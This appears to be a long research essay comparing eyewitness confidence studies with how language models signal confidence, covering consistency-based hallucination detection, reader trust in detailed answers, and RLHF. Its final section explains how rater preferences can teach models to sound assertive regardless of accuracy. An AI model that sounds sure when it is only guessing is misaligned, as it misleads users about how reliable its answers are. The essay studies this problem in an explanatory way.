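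Willingness to choose may also contribute. Students who remembered more details were more likely to pick someone, and 93 of the 165 saw a lineup without the robber, where any choice was wrong. Controlling for this reduces the correlation from −0.21 to about −0.12. Willingness to choose is probably not the whole explanation, because Cutler and colleagues found a similar relationship in lineups that contained the robber. It cannot explain why students who remembered more details were less accurate in those lineups, because choosing nobody was always wrong and only 4 of the 72 students did so.

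Cutler and colleagues suggest that witnesses may decide whether to choose someone partly by how much they recall about the crime. If so, witnesses make the same inference about themselves that mock jurors make about them. A witness who clearly remembers the yellow sweater may conclude that her memory of the robbery is good and so feel able to pick a face.

The correlation in the second study is small, and part of it may arise because different students saw different films, so good memory for detail shouldn't be treated as a sign that a witness is wrong. Simon cites a field study in Tokyo that found no relationship between memory for an event and accuracy in identifying a person. In Cutler and colleagues' experiment, how well students estimated the robber's height and weight was also almost unrelated to whether they identified him (a correlation of −0.04). The safest conclusion is that a witness's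 memory for other details is very weak evidence of how well she remembers a face.

Simon's explanation is that people store the parts of an event separately, and that the parts fade at different rates. A witness who recalls that the robber took a Diet Pepsi is probably right about the drink, but that is no reason to trust her memory of his face.

This is consistent with the earlier point that someone who can describe the wallpaper in a house has probably been inside. Similarly, an accurate account of what was on a shop's counter is good evidence that a witness was in the shop. But in most identification cases, everyone accepts that the witness was there, and the question is whether she remembers the face.

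Even vivid details can be false. In an experiment Loftus and Palmer published in 1974, people who had been led to think a crashing car was going fast were more likely to report broken glass, although there was none. Simon notes that people remember the gist best, while exact details fade fastest and are most open to outside influence. By the time of a trial, a witness may have filled gaps in her memory with things she heard or assumed. Each extra detail also gives her another chance to be wrong, as the earlier arithmetic on long answers showed.

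### Vivid memories and confidence

Vividness is how strongly a person seems to re-experience something when remembering it. A witness feels it directly and may use it to judge whether she is right, while jurors can only infer it from what she says. In *Does the Experience of Remembering Differentially Influence the Factual Accuracy of Recognition*, Windsor, Dering and Donaldson (2026) tested how closely vividness corresponds to accuracy.

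In the first study, students looked at 160 photographs of natural scenes, such as mountains and flowers, for two seconds each. They then saw 36 pairs of photographs and chose the one they had seen before. After each choice, they rated from 0 to 100 how vividly they remembered the picture and how confident they were, and said whether they had the experience of remembering it. The researchers analysed 2,194 choices by 64 students, and 62% were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

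| Type of choice | Average confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| With the experience of remembering | 62.9 |
| Without the experience of remembering | 28.2 |
| Right | 50.2 |
| Wrong | 41.3 |

Students' confidence was about 35 points higher when they had the experience of remembering, but only 9 points higher when they were right. Vividness and confidence correlated at 0.82, though that figure may be somewhat too high because the students rated the two one after the other on similar sliders.

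A vivid memory can be real but of the wrong thing. In a third of the pairs, the new photograph resembled a different one that the students had seen earlier. They were slightly more confident about these pairs than about pairs in which the new photograph resembled the correct one (48.7 against 44.6), but they were right no more often. Windsor and colleagues suggest that some students were remembering the earlier photograph that the new one resembled. They add that a witness could make the same mistake with an innocent person who looks like a neighbour.

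The second study used a task in which answers could be nearly right. Students saw a cross on a circle, followed by a photograph. Later they saw the photograph again, rated how vividly they remembered it, marked where the cross had been, and rated how confident they were in that position. After leaving out three people who appeared to be guessing throughout, the researchers had 5,040 answers from 29 students.

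The students rated how vividly they remembered the photograph, while their confidence and accuracy concerned the position of the cross. Vividness had a correlation of 0.74 with confidence but only 0.39 with accuracy, so a vivid memory of the photograph went with much more confidence about the position but only somewhat more accuracy. A witness who trusts her memory of a robber because she clearly remembers the shop may be making a similar error.

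Windsor and colleagues conclude that the experience of remembering affects confidence more than it affects accuracy. The results fit this conclusion but don't prove it, because the researchers measured how vividly people remembered things but did not vary it. Something else, such as a general tendency to give high ratings, could raise both vividness and confidence.

Correlations can also hide a useful relationship, as they did in the early lineup studies. The next table therefore shows accuracy at each level of confidence. The last column gives the second study's scores as the average distance between the student's mark and the cross.

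| Confidence | First study: share right | Second study: average error |
|---|---|---|
| About 75 to 100 | 78% | 22° |
| About 50 to 75 | 61% | 37° |
| About 25 to 50 | 57% | 73° |
| About 0 to 25 | 57% | 83° |
| Random guessing | 50% | 90° |

In the second study, confidence was a fairly good guide to accuracy on average, though some very confident answers were far off. In the first study, only the highest level of confidence made much difference, raising the chance that a choice was right from 62% to 78%. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, which on the Forensic Science Regulator's scale does not help to decide the matter.

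Windsor and colleagues advise against using a witness's confidence as a substitute for accuracy. Their results are a reason for caution about vivid memories, but they do not overturn the evidence that confidence is informative in well-run lineups. The first study asked people to recognise landscapes they had seen for two seconds among many similar ones, choosing one picture from every pair, whereas a witness at a lineup is looking for one person and can say that he is not there.

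### Which cues people use to judge someone else's memory

Someone judging another person's memory has even less evidence than the person remembering. *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context* (Helm and Chen, 2025) reviews research on the cues people use and adds an experiment. Mock jurors tend to believe a witness more when she gives more detail, sounds more confident and avoids even small inconsistencies. But detail can mislead, and an inconsistency is weak evidence about the rest of an account. Confidence is more useful, provided the police recorded it under fair conditions.

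Mistaken beliefs about memory may lead people to give detail too much weight. In a survey published in 2011, 63% of 1,500 members of the US public agreed that memory works like a video camera, while none of the experts surveyed did. If memory worked that way, one sharp detail would suggest that the rest was sharp too.

People are only moderately good at telling true memories of events from false ones. Simon reports that in laboratory studies they were right between 50% and 75% of the time, where 50% is chance. In *Mock-Juror Belief of Accurate and Inaccurate Eyewitnesses* (Lindsay, Wells and O'Connor, 1989), lawyers questioned 16 witnesses to a staged crime in a real courthouse. The 178 students who watched the recordings believed the witnesses 69% of the time.

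Helm and Chen recorded people who had watched a film of a laptop theft and then picked someone from a lineup. Each of 487 US adults watched four of these recordings, two with a correct identification and two with a false one, without knowing how many were false. They believed 78% of the correct identifications and 37% of the false ones. Their belief in a witness was therefore evidence that the identification was correct, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.1.

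Helm and Chen also compared the words in the written explanations of the 309 participants who judged at least three of the four witnesses correctly with those of the other 178. The more successful group more often referred to what witnesses had said about their confidence, their view of the thief, the difficulty of the choice and their memory for strangers. The less successful group used the word "details" more often, about 2.7 times per thousand words compared with at most 1.7 in the other group. One of them trusted a witness for "mentioning specific features like the distinct red jacket". This group also drew conclusions from signs such as hesitation, even when the witness had stated how confident she was.

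The witnesses' own confidence ratings were useful evidence of their accuracy. Those who chose correctly gave average ratings of 84 and 77 out of 100 for the two thieves in the study, while those who chose wrongly gave 58 and 53.

The comparison between the groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because four judgements each are too few to separate skill from luck. If everyone had been equally skilled, about 66% would have judged at least three witnesses correctly by chance, and 63% actually did. The less successful group may therefore have included many people who were just as skilled but less lucky. Helm and Chen also analysed the participants' explanations, not how much detail each witness gave, so they cannot show that the more detailed witnesses were wrong more often.

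Participants who first read a warning that a convincing witness may be mistaken did not judge the witnesses significantly better than participants who read no instructions. Neither did those who read figures showing how often witnesses are right at low, moderate and high confidence. When an identification was false, participants who were surer of their judgement were no more likely to judge it correctly. In a jury, the most certain member could therefore persuade the others to believe a mistaken witness.

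## Where models resemble eyewitnesses and where they differ

Pristine lineup conditions keep influences other than memory from affecting a witness's confidence. The table adapts these conditions to a language model that recalls something from its weights.

| Condition | Witness at a well-run lineup | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence depends on the strength of the memory | Yes, through how well a face matches it | Partly for internal confidence, very little for wording |
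| The question does not suggest an answer | Yes, with a fair lineup and an officer who cannot identify the suspect | Often not, and small changes of format can matter too |
| No feedback comes first | Yes | No, because post-training consists largely of feedback |
| Confidence goes on record at once | Yes | Yes for internal confidence, no for a percentage requested later |
| "None of these" is a real option | Yes, after a warning that the culprit may be absent | Depends on the model and its instructions |

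### A signal tied to memory

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's internal confidence reflects the strength of the evidence, as a witness's confidence can at a lineup. They asked questions with two possible answers and measured the gap between the answers' logits, the scores a model computes before converting them into probabilities. Most of the tasks used images, but one required the model to judge from memory which of two cities has more people.

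Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, got 61.8% of 50,000 comparisons of city populations right. Among pairs with similar population ratios, it was right more often when the gap between its scores was larger. Its internal confidence therefore helped predict whether a particular answer was right, beyond what the ease of the comparison would predict.

The researchers also tested a prediction about mistakes. When one city is far larger than the other, the evidence should strongly favour the larger one. If a model still picks the smaller city, the evidence probably favoured that city only slightly, so the model's confidence should be low. As the difference in population grew, internal confidence rose on right answers and fell on wrong ones. Gemma 3 12B, another open model, showed the same pattern.

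In a further test, a model judged the contrast of two patches and was told to withdraw any answer that had less than a 60% chance of being right. It withdrew 87.7% of its answers. The ones it kept were right 99.95% of the time, compared with 92.2% of all its answers, so keeping an answer had a likelihood ratio of about 170. But 91.2% of the withdrawn answers were also right. The model was much more cautious than the instruction required, and a withdrawal was almost no evidence of a mistake.

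### Neutral questions and the option to abstain

Chat users seldom take as much care to word questions neutrally as police can when they run a lineup, and many include their own guess. In the *Seinfeld* test, an untidy message that named the correct character often led Claude Opus 4.8 to answer incorrectly.

Even changes that carry no hint can alter an answer. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave 16 models multiple-choice questions in several equivalent formats, such as with the options reordered. On a set of medical questions, each model's overall accuracy barely changed, but the models they report in detail gave different answers to more than half of the questions depending on the format. A jury would doubt a witness who picked a different man whenever the police rearranged the photographs, but a user who asks a model a question only once doesn't see that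 its answer can change in the same way.

Models also differ in how readily they reject all the options. The models in Abdallah and colleagues' tests seldom chose "None of the above" even when it was correct, while GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions in Kalai and colleagues' test. A confident answer from a model that often abstains is more like an identification by a witness who was willing to pick nobody.

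### Feedback and the timing of confidence

A witness may confuse what she saw with something she imagined or heard later. Psychologists call the ability to tell perceived from imagined things reality monitoring. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a test of it for six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. In half the trials, a model read a pair of words and copied the second. In the rest, it read only the first word and generated the second. It then had to identify whether the second word came from the user or itself, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

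In the first experiment, with 3,456 trials, the question about the source came straight after each pair. The models always recognised their own words but made some mistakes about words they had read, mainly when they had miscopied them. Their confidence was higher when they were right.

The second experiment collected 72,000 judgements. Each model went through 10 or 20 pairs before answering questions about their source. Accuracy fell to 66% for words the model had read and 48% for its own, and confidence no longer tracked accuracy. Within a conversation, average confidence on right and wrong answers differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale.

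That average combines two small, opposite effects. Without feedback, confidence was 0.06 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. When the researchers told the models after each answer whether it was correct, confidence was 0.06 points lower on right answers. With feedback and the shorter list, Llama 3.3 70B was better at identifying the source, but the AUC of its confidence was 0.34, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

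Timing also mattered in the first experiment. For Gemma 3 12B, the association between confidence and accuracy was 0.77 when all the questions came in one message and −0.28 when they came in separate messages (0 means no association).

As with witnesses, feedback weakened the link between the models' confidence and their accuracy. But praise makes mistaken witnesses more confident, whereas these models received truthful corrections and became slightly less confident overall. The experiments also tested memory for a conversation, not recall of what the models learned in training. The earlier words should still have been in the text the model was processing, but the researchers left the limit on that text's length at the software's default. If some conversations exceeded the limit, the model would have lost the earliest pairs and had to guess.

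Models also make a well-known human memory error. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they often "recognise" a word that was not on a list but is related to the words that were. Unlike people, the models recalled the lists almost perfectly.

### First judgement or courtroom testimony

A model's internal confidence is its closest equivalent to a witness's first statement. The model produces it along with the answer, before anyone reacts, and in Kumaran and colleagues' simpler tasks it behaved like a measure of the evidence. Assured prose is more like testimony from a witness who has told her story many times and been encouraged before reaching court. Post-training has already rewarded this style, and the model uses it even for facts it has barely learned.

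The likelihood ratios given earlier support this comparison, because even after post-training, high internal confidence was much stronger evidence of accuracy than unhedged wording.

There are several places where the comparison could fail:

- **Post-training changes internal confidence too.** Huang and colleagues found that it made high internal confidence much weaker evidence of accuracy, so an assistant's internal confidence is not an untouched first impression.
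- **The best evidence comes from questions with two options.** When someone asks for an obscure person's birthplace, the model has to choose among thousands. On questions about blurred scenes of objects, which need more complex reasoning, internal confidence still predicted accuracy, but it no longer fell on mistakes as the images became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues cannot tell whether their theory fails there or whether blur is a poor measure of the evidence the model uses.
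- **In some models, internal confidence carries no information about accuracy.** Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, measured it in LLaDA 8B, which fills in a whole answer over many passes instead of writing from left to right. On PopQA's obscure subjects, its average confidence was 96.4% for right answers and 96.5% for wrong ones, and the AUC was 0.50. Models that write word by word may do better, but the result is a warning against assuming that any internal number measures memory.
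- **Some models' visible behaviour is informative.** A decision to answer had a likelihood ratio of up to 25 for Gemini 4 Carbon, so the courtroom comparison suits models that answer almost everything better than those that often abstain.

### When a witness changes her account

Lawyers often use a change in a witness's account to discredit all of it. *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews* (Krix, Sauerland and colleagues, 2015) tested whether this is fair. The researchers showed 84 German police students a two-minute film of a wallet theft and had them describe it about half an hour later and again after a week. They also asked 81 experienced Dutch detectives to estimate how accurate such descriptions would be.

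| Detail in the second account | Actual accuracy | Detectives' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the first account | 92% | 55% |
| New | 86% | 29% |
| Contradicts the first account | 40% | 25% |

New details in the second account were almost as accurate as repeated ones. The detectives had expected them to be nearly as unreliable as contradictions, often because they suspected that the witness had picked them up from other people or the news. The number of new details was also unrelated to the accuracy of the whole second account (a correlation of −0.03). A new detail need not be an invention, because a different question in the second interview can remind the witness of something they had not mentioned in the first.

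Contradictions are more informative. Only about 3% of the details in the second account contradicted the first, but these were usually wrong. Witnesses who contradicted themselves more often were less accurate about everything else, with a correlation of −0.32. This corresponds to about 10% of the variation in accuracy, so a contradiction justifies some caution about the rest of the account but not dismissing it.

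The witnesses in this experiment were honest, encountered no misleading information and described the event only twice. Witnesses in real cases may repeat a mistake because they remember their first statement, so consistency over many interviews is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

### Asking a model the same question many times

Repeated questioning is much more useful with a model than with a witness, because a model can answer the same question in many separate conversations and, with memory features switched off, none of the answers affects the others. Most of the answers should agree if the model has learned the fact well. If it has learned only what kind of answer fits, random choices between words will produce different names or dates.

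Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024), in *InterrogateLLM*, took the idea from police interviews, in which investigators question a suspect repeatedly and look for inconsistencies. Their method works backwards from the answer:

1. Ask the model a question, such as which actors appeared in a particular film.
2. Give the answer to one or more models and ask for the question that would lead to it. Repeat this five times per model.
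3. Convert the original question and the reconstructed ones into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measure how similar they are.
4. If the similarity is below a chosen cutoff, flag the answer as a probable hallucination.

If a model invents a film's cast list, a question reconstructed from that list is likely to be about a different film. Llama 2 7B failed to give a sufficiently accurate cast for 87% of the films. When three models reconstructed the questions, the method separated Llama's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.87. An earlier method, which checked the answer against repeated answers to the same question, scored 0.82.

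Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared repeated answers by their meaning. One of their examples asks which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. A model sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The simplest version of their method has three steps:

1. Ask the question ten times, with the random element in word choice switched on.
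2. Group answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of answers in one group. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If six are G12C and four are G12D, it is 0.67, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. High entropy suggests that the answers are guesses.

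Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79. Entropy based on exact wording scored 0.69, because it counts different phrasings of one answer as disagreement. In Sadi and colleagues' study, the hedges and emphasis in a single answer scored only 0.56, though that study used different questions and models.

For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims. They had a model write questions that each claim would answer, then had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. Checking each claim separately can reveal a doubtful date even when the other details in a biography are correct.

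The method can group answers incorrectly. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly flagged a correct reply. The groups can also depend on the order in which the program compares the answers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) reduces this problem by letting an answer belong partly to several groups.

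### How often a repeated answer is right

High agreement among a model's answers does not give the probability that the most common answer is right. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, asked five commercial models each question 50 times. They used half of the answers to find the most common one and the other half to measure how often it appeared. Using the same answers for both steps would exaggerate agreement, because an answer can be the most common partly by luck.

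The table gives their results on PopQA. Calibration error is again in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error of stated confidence | Calibration error of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 37.6 | 26.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5% | 27.7 | 38.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.8% | 45.9 | 30.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 40.9% | 43.1 | 30.2 |
| Mistral Large | 38.9% | 47.2 | 47.4 |

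Agreement was better calibrated than stated confidence for three of the five models here, and in 12 of 15 comparisons across three question sets. But its calibration errors were still large. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 gave its most common answer 83.5% of the time on average, but its accuracy was only 48.2%. Agreement can still separate right answers from wrong ones despite poor calibration, but a user who saw eight matching answers out of ten and assumed the answer was 80% likely to be right would often be badly misled.

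### Errors that stay the same

Asking a model the same question repeatedly cannot expose a mistake that it makes every time. Darshan and colleagues asked a model three times which sport Masahito Noto plays, and each time it answered baseball, although he is a footballer. As in the example of Ian Fleming and *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, the model may associate the question more strongly with the wrong answer than with the right one.

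Darshan and colleagues divided wrong answers into those that mostly repeated and those that varied. Disagreement between answers separated varying errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.96, but for repeated errors the AUC was 0.34 to 0.55, or roughly chance. They note that this contrast is partly circular, because they used agreement both to define the two groups and to test detection. When they instead measured differences across the whole response, the gap shrank but remained in all 12 combinations of models and question sets.

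Repeated errors made up 59% to 77% of the errors for three of the four models, but only 16% to 30% for the fourth, Dream 7B. Each question had only three answers, and two matching wrong answers counted as a repeated error, so these shares include some coincidences.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter definition, counting an error as repeated only if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Semantic entropy was again no better than chance at detecting these errors. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from answer to answer, but repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. If newer models follow the same trend, a larger share of their errors will pass a consistency check.

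More consistent models may even be more prone to some mistakes. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after adjusting for the models' scores on standard tests.

### Questions with several right answers

A model can also fail a consistency check because it has learned more than one right answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares two questions about headache drugs. The first asks for the active ingredient in Tylenol, and 18 of 20 answers are correctly "acetaminophen", so agreement is 0.9. The second asks for any headache drug sold without a prescription. Again 18 of 20 answers are right, but 12 name ibuprofen and only 6 name acetaminophen. Acetaminophen is still a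 correct answer, but its agreement score is only 0.3.

They tested this with 12,000 questions that had one, two, four or six right answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy rose from 48.0% with one right answer to 61.7% with six, while confidence based on agreement fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. Confidence fell nearly three times as much as it did for the 8B version, probably because the larger model had learned more of the right answers. Adding the probabilities of several likely answers reduces the problem, but the total measures the model's confidence that it has some right answer and doesn't identify which answers are right.

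A disagreement is therefore good evidence of guessing only when the question has one right answer. "When was this botanist born?" has one, but "What is this botanist known for?" may have several.

### One model, many conversations

A witness saw the event, so lawyers can ask how far away she stood, how good the light was and how long she looked. A model learned from other people's accounts, which may be wrong, and users usually cannot find out how many accounts there were or whether they agreed. A witness's accurate description of a shop's counter suggests that she was there, but the same description from a model is at most evidence that somebody wrote about the counter.

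A model's tone also depends heavily on how its developers built and trained it. In Ranjan and colleagues' second experiment, the best predictor of confidence was which model was answering. The odds of a higher confidence rating were about 40 times as great for the most confident model as for the least confident, a difference unrelated to whether any particular answer was right. Witnesses also differ in how confident they tend to be, but a lineup officer can ask each one to judge a particular face.

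Finally, a mistaken witness usually affects one case, while a model can repeat a stable error to everyone who asks the question. Two friends who hear from the same model that Noto plays baseball have only one source between them. A different model is a more independent check. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer. Other pairs of models may share more of their mistakes, especially if they learned from the same texts.

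A model is easier to test than an eyewitness. Researchers can ask one model thousands of questions with known answers and measure how often its confident answers are right, but they can't test the witness in a particular trial on thousands of staged crimes.

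## How people judge confident, detailed answers, and what training on those judgements does

Most users read one answer and decide whether to believe it, much as mock jurors decide whether to believe a witness. Few test the model on thousands of questions first. Developers also collect people's judgements of answers and train models on them, so later models can learn a style that misleads readers.

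### How well readers separate right answers from wrong ones

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. The study recruited 301 people in the United States and used three models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects. GPT-4o-mini answered 336 short trivia questions from TriviaQA.

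For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured internal confidence as the probability a model gave its chosen letter, divided by the total probability it gave all four letters. For the trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". They chose questions that covered the range of internal confidence roughly evenly.

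Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' usual style.

| Model | Share of answers right | AUC of internal confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

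Readers did only slightly better than chance, and much worse than the models' probabilities. The explanations therefore left out much of the information about reliability that those probabilities contained.

Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, their estimates had a calibration error of about 29 percentage points, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. They had little knowledge to check the answers against. When they answered the multiple-choice questions with the model's help, they chose its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

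### Longer explanations and more confident wording

In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues kept the models' answers the same but changed the explanations. Each explanation began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure", or similar words. Explanations were long (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words), or just a statement of certainty with the answer (about 9 words).

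Readers trusted "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the bare statement. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the statistical test favoured no effect of length.

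Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers assigned wording such as "I am sure" at random, regardless of the model's confidence, so relying on it did not help people judge the answers.

The researchers then filtered their existing ratings to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept ratings of "I am not sure" explanations only if internal confidence was low, and ratings of "I am sure" explanations only if it was high. Among the remaining ratings, readers' calibration and AUC improved for all three models.

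This suggests that readers can use signals of reliability in an answer's wording. However, the researchers chose the cutoffs for low and high confidence to fit the same data, though they report that the exact values mattered little. They also did not test a live model that adjusted its wording this way. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions correctly, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one, and participants had no way to look it up.

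### Newer tests of readers

These models are several generations old, and the researchers did not choose the questions for their rarity. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the same conclusion, though none focuses on long-tail facts.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) tested four ways of showing confidence, such as a percentage or a label, beside chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Readers rated answers marked high-confidence as only slightly more accurate than those marked low-confidence (3.77 against 3.62, with a standard deviation of about 0.9). They also rated right answers above wrong ones, but correctness accounted for less than 1% of the variation in their ratings. This would correspond to an AUC of about 0.55 if the ratings were roughly normally distributed.

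Explanations can raise people's confidence far more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Reading an explanation raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be chance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the style of an explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy.

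Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked five groups of 25 high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Few of the participants could solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The last column below shows the likelihood ratio of a participant accepting an answer, calculated from the study's results.

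| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.3 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures support a weaker claim. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by 4, while the full reasoning increased acceptance only of right answers. Readers who saw arguments for and against accepted wrong answers least often. But each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so differences of up to about 14 points could be due to chance. In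 every group, a reader's acceptance was weak evidence that the answer was right.

Readers' sense that they had understood the model was also a poor guide to accuracy. Those who found its full reasoning helpful accepted 87% of the answers, and those who did not accepted 36%. The published figures imply that about 55% of the answers were right in the first case and 44% in the second. Finding the reasoning helpful therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 as evidence that an answer was right.

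Experts have more knowledge to judge answers by. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists reviewed a model's answers about scholarly work, and all ten noticed incorrect ones without prompting. The study describes some answers that get the main idea right but the values or technical terms wrong, which a non-specialist would find hard to spot. It does not establish how many errors the experts missed. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more fluent and plausible. Students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) described hallucinations as "convincing", "specific" and "logical".

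### Why readers take detail for knowledge

Treating detail as a sign of knowledge is sensible when the source is a person. Bower, Han and colleagues (2024), in *How experts and novices judge other people’s knowledgeability from language use*, asked 100 people to describe pictures on subjects such as film directors and basketball, and to answer trivia questions on the same subjects. Another 160 people then read pairs of descriptions and guessed which writer had scored higher on the trivia. They were right 65% of the time after one description from each writer and 74% after twelve. The researchers estimate that the best possible accuracy was about 79%.

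Raters counted the specific statements in each description, such as the name of an author in a picture. People who got over 90% of the trivia right made about three times as many specific statements as people who got less than half right (1.68 per description against 0.55). They did not clearly use more words, so specificity was a useful sign of trivia knowledge and length was of little use.

Bower and colleagues also fitted statistical models to see how true and false statements affected each comparison. The table converts their results into odds. The first column of figures shows how one additional specific statement changed the odds that its writer was the more knowledgeable of the two. The other columns show how it changed the odds that a reader would choose that writer.

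| One more specific statement | Writer knew more | Chosen by readers who got 50% of the trivia right | Chosen by readers who got 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | × 1.25 | × 1.38 | × 1.38 |
| False | × 0.96 | × 1.15 | × 1.00 |

A false detail was almost no evidence about the writer's knowledge, but less knowledgeable readers still gave some credit for it. This did little harm in the experiment, because only 14% of the specific statements were false. The researchers had told the writers to describe a picture in general terms if they knew nothing specific about it, and most seem to have done so.

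A language model often gives many details even about obscure subjects. In Saeed and Razniewski's encyclopedia test, nearly every article contained at least ten checkable claims, however obscure its subject. Readers who treat detail as a sign of knowledge, as they would with a person, will therefore credit a model with knowledge it may not have.

### When only the detail or tone changes

Researchers can measure how much detail itself persuades people only if they vary it while keeping accuracy the same. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) did this with 304 US adults. They rated how likely a factual claim was to be true, read an AI answer to a related question, and then rated the claim again. The AI's factual answers were always right, though the participants did not know this. Participants also did a similar task with opinions.

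A low-detail response cited one source and gave one key fact. A high-detail response had at least two sources, two key facts and two statistics. The researchers also made each response hedged, neutral or emphatic.

Detail made people more likely to change sides, multiplying the odds by about 2.4 in the statistical model's estimate for hedged responses. Detail also moved people's ratings about 4 points further towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale.

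Neutral responses were the most persuasive, moving ratings by an average of 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 for emphatic responses and 10.6 for hedged ones. Emphatic responses were not significantly better than hedged ones at making people change sides. Wu and colleagues found that the model they used wrote neutrally by default. Most wrong answers in Sadi and colleagues' study were also written in a neutral style.

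All the factual answers in the experiment were right, so it does not test invented detail. Participants who believed the answers therefore became more accurate, and the share of claims they judged correctly rose from 63% to 80%. Wu and colleagues also mention an experiment by Danry and others in which misleading AI explanations were more persuasive than accurate ones. Neither experiment isolates the effect of adding false details to an answer whose main point stays the same.

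### From raters' preferences to a model's habits

Developers use people's judgements in a common form of post-training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It has three steps:

1. Raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one, or give each a score.
2. The developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict the raters' preferences. It gives each answer a number, r, called its reward.
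3. The developer trains the language model to write answers that earn high rewards.

In a standard version of the second step, the rewards for answers A and B give the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability is 50% if the rewards are equal and 73% if A's is higher by 1. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. If raters often prefer the longer or more assertive of two answers, longer and more assertive answers will get higher rewards, and the third step will favour them even on questions the raters never saw.

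Missed errors have a similar effect. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of knowing an obscure fact, and raters catch 70% of errors in hedged answers but only 40% in assertive ones. Raters will then judge a hedged guess to be right 37% of the time (10% correct plus 27% wrong but missed), compared with 64% for an assertive guess. These figures are invented, but they show how raters could unintentionally teach a model to sound sure.

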